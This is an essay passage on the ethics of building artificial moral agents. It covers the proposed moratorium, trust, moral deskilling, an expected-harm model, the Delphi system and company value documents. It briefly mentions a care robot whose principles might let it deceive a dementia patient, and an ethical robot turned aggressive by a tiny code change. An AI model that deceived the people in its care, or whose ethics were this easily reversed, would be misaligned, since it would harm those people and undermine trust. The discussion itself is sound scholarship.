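The scope of the moratorium is not quite clear. In their conclusion, they apply it to robots "claiming to have ethical reasoning skills". A company could comply by selling the same robot without the claim. Buyers would be less likely to think that the robot cared about them, but it could still hurt them. In their abstract, they oppose developing any commercially available artificial moral agent until someone justifies doing so. To enforce that version, a regulator would have to inspect the software and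 decide which programs reason about ethics, which is debatable even for a car that counts pedestrians before it swerves.

Winfield builds experimental robots that follow simple ethical rules, but he doubts that anyone should use them in the real world. He values the research as science because he wants to know whether a computer can model moral behaviour. Yet in Poulsen and colleagues he calls the plea to halt commercial development premature, since no such development had begun in 2019. If these machines ever became practical, he would want a public consultation first and then stricter regulation than ordinary robots get. He and the critics therefore want much the same order of events. Coming early is also not a serious fault in a ban, since acting early helped governments agree to ban blinding lasers.

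Formosa and Ryan reject blanket arguments for and against artificial moral agents. They want researchers to develop these machines responsibly and judge each use by its context. They would be cautious about robots that care for children or frail old people, and they think governments should either ban robots designed to kill or think very carefully before using them. They could therefore support a moratorium on one kind of machine while opposing a general one.

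A 2020 commentary in *Science and Engineering Ethics*, which had published the critique, rejected the moratorium and made a presumptive case for selling the machines. It pointed out that a ban would limit what people may do for a living and take a choice away from willing customers to protect them, even if they knew exactly what they were buying. If manufacturers mislead people, a government can use milder remedies, such as rules on advertising.

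This is a good reply for someone who buys a companion robot for herself. It is much weaker in consequential domains, where the buyer is seldom the person the machine decides about. Hospitals choose triage software, and banks choose lending programs. Patients and borrowers have made no choice that a ban would take away, and they may never learn that the machine exists. Restricting these sales protects people from the effects of someone else's purchase, and even strong opponents of paternalism usually allow governments to do that.

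### What researchers learn from building them

Some reasons for doing machine ethics do not depend on forecasts. In 1994, the computer scientist James Gips hoped that people would learn to behave more ethically by building ethical reasoning systems. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins doubt this, citing psychological research on how emotion, evolution and irrelevant features of a situation shape people's moral judgments. They conclude that a machine built around an ethical theory would reveal little about human morality.

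They may be right about psychology, but a programmer can still learn something about the theory. To write a program that allocates intensive care beds, for example, she must choose between saving the most people and saving the most years of life. A philosopher could have noticed this choice without a computer, but someone has to make it before the program can run.

Formosa and Ryan give a more ambitious example. The Andersons built a program called MedEthEx, which learned from experts' judgments about cases in medical ethics. The Andersons say it led them to a principle that was implicit in those judgments but that nobody had stated before. Formosa and Ryan admit that people might have found the principle some other way. The principle also reflects only what those experts had in common, so if they all gave too little weight to patients' wishes, it would too.

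Winfield reports concluding from his experiments with a robot facing a balanced dilemma that it is a fallacy to think robots can resolve dilemmas better than people. In later work, he and a colleague made an ethical robot competitive or aggressive by changing less than one line of code. The robot's ethical rules took up only a few lines, so anyone who could change those lines could reverse its behaviour. A larger system would not have this weakness in the same form, but a hospital would want to know whether the system had other weaknesses.

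Both findings are reasons to slow deployment. They came from prototypes, so a ban on all research would have prevented them. Herzog (2021), in *Three Risks That Caution Against a Premature Implementation of Artificial Moral Agents*, takes a similar view. He thinks scientific work on these machines poses no real threat as long as researchers analyse and document its limits, and he directs his warnings at companies that use the results too soon.

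### Trusting a moral machine

Some machine ethicists think that people will trust robots more if the robots can reason about ethics. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask what the public is supposed to trust. Trusting the algorithm would require opening it to scrutiny, trusting the designers would require a code of conduct, and trusting the development process would require standards and certificates like those for fair-trade goods. They add that, strictly speaking, people only rely on objects rather than trust them, since someone whose car fails to start is disappointed but does not feel betrayed.

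Formosa and Ryan answer that trust has two dimensions, and that ethical reasoning may affect them differently. The first is confidence that something will behave predictably. A simple bomb explodes unless it is faulty, but a weapon with ethical constraints might not explode if it detects a child, which makes it harder to predict. The second depends on understanding why someone acts as they do. People could trust a machine in this way if they knew its principles. But a care robot's principles might allow it to deceive a patient with dementia so that she takes her medicine, and learning this would do little to reassure them.

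Winfield doubts that ethical behaviour would increase trust, and points out that nobody will know without field trials. He thinks explanations matter more. An old woman should be able to ask her care robot why it did something, or what it would do if she fell, and get a plain answer. If the robot then behaves as she expects, she may come to trust it over time. Her trust would be based on what she had seen the robot do, and she could trust a robot without ethical reasoning just as well.

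Poulsen reports a study with 102 participants, which found a care robot that adapts to its user's values acceptable and usable. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would say that people may accept something that is not acceptable, such as phones that track their movements. Greater trust can also do harm. The doctors who followed errors planted in ChatGPT's output trusted it too much, and telling them that it had excellent values would probably not have made them check it more carefully. A company that wants people to trust its machine more should first show that the machine deserves more trust than it now gets.

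### Losing practice

The most common worry about successful moral machines is moral deskilling, the loss of moral skills that people no longer exercise. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins take the idea from the philosopher Shannon Vallor and connect it with Aristotle, who thought that people come to understand morality by practising it, and that this is part of a good life. If he was right, people would lose something by handing their moral decisions to machines, even if the machines made better decisions.

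Van Wynsberghe and Robbins give an example, for another purpose, of an elderly person who asks a robot for a fourth glass of wine. The Andersons say their robot would follow the doctor's instructions and might call the doctor instead of pouring. Neely thinks a robot that only fetches things should bring the wine, while a care robot should probably refuse, unless its patient is dying and comfort matters more than health. These answers are sensible, but if a daughter used to decide such things for her father, she had to think each time about his health, his pleasure and his right to run his own life, and with the robot in the house she can stop thinking about them.

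Machine ethicists are mostly unworried about moral deskilling. Poulsen compares the fear to Socrates' complaint that writing would make people forgetful, and says that people will go on practising morality for as long as they deal with one another. Neely expects people to keep making many decisions themselves, much as she does some arithmetic without a calculator. These replies make it unlikely that morality will disappear, but they don't show that particular skills will survive. A judge could remain a kind neighbour and a thoughtful mother while forgetting how to weigh a prisoner's remorse against the danger he poses, because nothing else in her life requires it.

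The Andersons predict the opposite of deskilling. They think human conduct could improve if robots behaved better than most people and served as role models. Neither side has offered much evidence. Researchers could get some by giving moral advice software to half the nurses on several wards for a year, then taking it away and comparing how well the two groups handle difficult cases.

Formosa and Ryan argue that it would be perverse to refuse to build better moral decision-makers so that people can go on making worse choices. They suggest that people could maintain their moral skills through relationships, literature and video games. They also point out that a single machine in a laboratory does not deskill anyone. Deskilling is therefore an objection to widespread use, and it becomes stronger as people hand over more decisions.

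Herzog has a different concern, which would remain even if everyone kept in practice. He imagines a "moral calculator" that helps people think through dilemmas. Everyone accepts an ordinary calculator's answers as correct, but an early moral calculator would cover only some of the considerations people find relevant. Employers would want it to save time, but it would save much only if staff accepted its output without long discussion. If everyone used it that way, the considerations it left out would gradually drop out of people's arguments too.

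He also imagines a "moral replica", an assistant that copies a chief executive's moral views so that she can make more decisions in a day. She could already hire people to carry out her wishes, but a human manager might object to sacking a sick employee, and the replica would not. The replica might have excellent moral competence by her standards, but it would be dangerous because it removes everyone who could have disagreed with her.

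### When research can increase harm

According to the inevitability argument, machine ethics is also justified because harmful machines are coming and research can make them less harmful. Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, reply that even if such machines existed, nobody would be obliged to use or develop them. Governments that own landmines have no duty to lay them or invent better ones. Sison and Redín are right that nobody would be obliged to use the machines. But someone who expects other people to lay mines has a reason to learn how to clear them, and defenders of the research can say they are in the same position.

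How good that defence is depends on the forecast, and a simple model with invented numbers shows why. Let *p* be the probability that an organisation will hand over a certain kind of decision if nobody does the research. The research raises this probability by *d*, perhaps because managers decide that an ethical machine is safe enough to buy. It also cuts the harm done by each deployment by a fraction *r*. Count the harm of one deployment without the research as 1. Expected harm is then *p* without the research and (*p* + *d*)(1 − *r*) with it, so the research reduces expected harm only if

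*d* < *p* × *r* / (1 − *r*)

Suppose the research removes 30 per cent of the harm, so that *r* is 0.3.

| Chance of deployment without the research | Rise at which expected harm stops falling | Largest rise possible |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 39 points | 10 points |
| 70% | 30 points | 30 points |
| 50% | 21 points | 50 points |
| 20% | 8.6 points | 80 points |

If deployment is already 90 per cent likely, the research can raise that likelihood by at most 10 points, far fewer than the 39 needed to cancel the improvement. If deployment is only 20 per cent likely, a rise to 30 per cent slightly increases expected harm, from 0.20 to 0.21 (0.3 × 0.7). The research cannot increase expected harm if *r* is at least 1 − *p*, because even if it made deployment certain, the harm would be 1 − *r*, which is then no more than *p*.

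Someone who believes that deployment is certain can therefore ignore the risk of encouraging it, since any improvement is a gain, but anyone who thinks it can still be stopped has to ask how large the encouragement is. Allen and his co-authors expected that ethical competence would let companies use machines where they would otherwise seem too risky, so *d* is probably above zero in at least some fields.

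The same research may also have opposite effects in different fields. Competition may make lenders automate regardless of what philosophers do, but parole boards have no competitors. So a method for making automated decisions fairer could reduce the harm lenders do, but it could also increase the harm done to prisoners if it persuades parole boards to adopt machines they would otherwise have refused.

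A moratorium is meant to keep *d* small while research continues. But if it covered only machines that reason about ethics, a lender could deploy a cruder program instead. The chance of deployment would stay at 90 per cent, and borrowers would lose the 30 per cent improvement. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would answer that ordinary safety engineering can supply the improvement. They are clearly right about a lift or a lawn mower, but less obviously right about a program whose worst fault is that it treats two groups of borrowers unequally.

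#### What the model leaves out

The largest omission is the benefit of deployment. Suppose each deployment also brings a benefit worth half the original harm, such as money the hospital saves on nurses. If the chance of deployment is 20 per cent without the research and 30 per cent with it, the research reduces the expected net loss from 0.10 to 0.06, even though the expected harm rises. In this example, any benefit worth more than a tenth of the original harm reverses the conclusion. However, adding benefits and harms together hides the fact that the hospital may get the savings while its patients suffer the harm.

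The model also assumes that *d* is positive, but research can make deployment less likely. A manager who reads that a robot turned aggressive after a tiny change in its code may cancel her order. Similarly, *r* could be negative if staff trust an "ethical" machine so much that they stop checking it. Finally, research costs money that might do more good elsewhere. The philosopher Ryan Tonkens suggests health care or public education. Formosa and Ryan fairly reply that other fields of research don't have to prove they are the best use of their funds.

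Nobody knows *p* either, and experts have been wrong about it in both directions. Sison and Redín observed that some machine ethicists had been calling artificial moral agents imminent since the mid-2000s, yet none had appeared 15 years later. In the same article, they saw signs that the commercial pressure was fading, citing a forecast that driverless cars would take 30 years to transform transport and Uber and Lyft's sales of their driverless car businesses. Waymo has since expanded its driverless taxi service to several American cities.

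### Does studying moral machines make people use them?

The risk that research encourages deployment is harder to judge because nobody has measured it. The closest test case is Delphi, a program that answered moral questions from the public. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, trained it on 1.7 million judgments about everyday situations. It classified killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong.

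On examples it had not seen, Delphi's judgments matched people's 92.8 per cent of the time, compared with 60.2 per cent for GPT-3, a leading language model of the time. The public demonstration received more than four million queries. If Delphi had been as accurate on those as in the test, it would still have given about 288,000 answers that conflicted with people's judgments, and people who wanted to embarrass it asked harder questions than those in the test.

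Jiang and colleagues justified the project with a version of the inevitability argument. They wrote that AI systems already make decisions with moral implications, from screening résumés to driving cars, and that regulation and human supervision cannot fully control systems of such speed, scale and complexity. They concluded that additional ways of aligning machines with human values were increasingly important.

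Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, objected to almost every part of this. The data came partly or wholly from Reddit, and where the earlier datasets recorded who labelled them, the labellers were mostly white and lived in the United States. Some of Delphi's judgments were not moral ones. One, that it is bad to drink soy milk if you are allergic to soy, is health advice. Another, that a Mormon should not drink coffee, is a church rule.

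Talat and colleagues' deeper objection is that an average of opinions cannot replace ethics. People work out what is right by arguing, and often by rejecting what most of their neighbours believe. A version of Delphi trained on slaveholders' opinions would have reported those opinions accurately and approved of slavery. Jiang and colleagues called Delphi descriptive because it reported what people think. Talat and colleagues answered that even if a program's makers call it descriptive, it gives you a norm when it tells you whether to do something you have not yet done.

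Jiang and colleagues did not claim that popular opinion settles moral questions. They cited the philosopher John Rawls, who thought that people should adjust their principles to fit their considered judgments, but should also give up common beliefs that conflict with justice. They meant Delphi to supply only the judgments. They admitted that it was biased and inconsistent and that its morality was mainly that of English-speaking Americans. This is a reasonable defence of an experiment, but members of the public who typed in a question received a two-word verdict with none of this explanation.

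Talat and colleagues end by warning researchers not to base their work on the assumption that technology will inevitably depend on automated moral judgments in which people have no part. They would prefer to study the ethics of systems that people use now or will use soon, with attention to transparency, democratic values and accountability. This focus would still allow research on moral reasoning in language models, which millions of people now use.

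Delphi's later history gives limited support to the fear that research makes deployment seem legitimate. Other researchers used Delphi to steer software agents in text-based stories and to help detect unsafe remarks in conversations, and its makers turned it into a hate speech detector. Delphi therefore moved quickly from an experiment into other systems, as Herzog would expect. But these were research projects too, and none of them used Delphi to decide loans or parole. One case also cannot show how often research like this leads to deployment in such decisions.

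### Companies that write down their models' values

*Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022), a later study that examined Delphi's moral principles, cites a further criticism by Talat and colleagues that some methods for training ethical models leave the values they teach unstated, and so mix several conflicting views. Unless those values are stated, people can't object to them or check whether the model has learned them.

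AI companies have since partly met this criticism. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which it revised in 2025, that sets out how its models should behave and whose instructions take priority when they conflict. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models. It relies more on judgment than on fixed rules, though it keeps a few absolute prohibitions. For now, it puts preserving human oversight ahead of the model's other ethical aims.

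These documents let outsiders compare a model's conduct with its maker's stated intentions, which was impossible with Delphi. Other objections remain. The companies chose the values themselves, although people worldwide must live with the results. The documents also describe what a company wants its model to do, and training may have failed to produce that behavior, so a hospital that agreed with every sentence would still need to test the model on its own cases.

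A value document could also encourage deployment in the way the critics fear. A hospital manager may take it as evidence that someone has dealt with the ethics, much as Cigna could point to a doctor's signature on each refusal. But the document doesn't show how often the model would give the wrong patient a bed. To avoid this misunderstanding, a company could publish test results alongside its principles and name the uses it has no evidence for.

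Language models also make the moratorium harder to apply. A company may study a model's moral reasoning, train the model to improve it and sell that same model to the public, with no separate step between research and deployment. Because the product is sold as a general assistant and not as an artificial moral agent, a ban on robots that are claimed to have ethical skills might not cover it at all. Millions of people already use these models, so work on their values can hardly make their general use much more likely, and any real improvement is probably worth having. However, where a court has not yet let a model decide anything, a regulator could still stop it from doing so.

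### "If I do not build it, someone else will"

Engineers who have doubts about a system often build it anyway because they expect somebody else will if they refuse. This is a narrower form of the inevitability argument, because the engineer claims only that her own refusal would change nothing.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined such excuses in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. In his best-known example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each eats one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The bandits later feel guilty, so on the next raid each takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, and each bandit says he has harmed nobody, but the villagers go just as hungry as before. Glover concludes that a harm too small to notice still counts as a share of the total.

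This rebuts the excuse that one engineer among hundreds contributes too little to matter, but it does not quite answer the engineer who says that a replacement would do exactly her share. Derek Parfit discussed this sort of case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway, so if that were a good excuse, neither would have done wrong. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it makes no difference by itself.

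A developer may argue, more convincingly than the gunmen, that she would build the system more carefully than her rival. Suppose again that her version would do 30 per cent less harm, and that only one of them will get the contract. If the rival's version would do 1 unit of harm, hers would do 0.7. If she refuses, the expected harm equals the chance that the rival builds the system, so building it herself reduces expected harm only if that chance is above 70 per cent. If the chance is 50 per cent, refusing lowers the expected harm from 0.7 to 0.5, even though her version is less harmful than the rival's.

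The calculation also assumes that she replaces the rival. If they both sell their systems, hers adds to the harm unless it takes customers from his. If he needs two more years to finish, her refusal gives a legislature two years to act, which may matter more than whether he eventually finishes.

Five companies that all reason in this way can make one another's predictions come true, like the lenders who automated because each expected the other to. Any one of them would lose by refusing alone, as Anthropic found when it refused the Pentagon. But a company could promise not to build a system as long as its four rivals make the same promise and let someone check that they keep it. It loses nothing if they refuse, because it is then free to build. If a developer won't make even that offer, her competitors aren't forcing her to build. A developer who says she has no choice should at least be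 able to say which rival would build the system instead, how soon, and how much worse that version would be.
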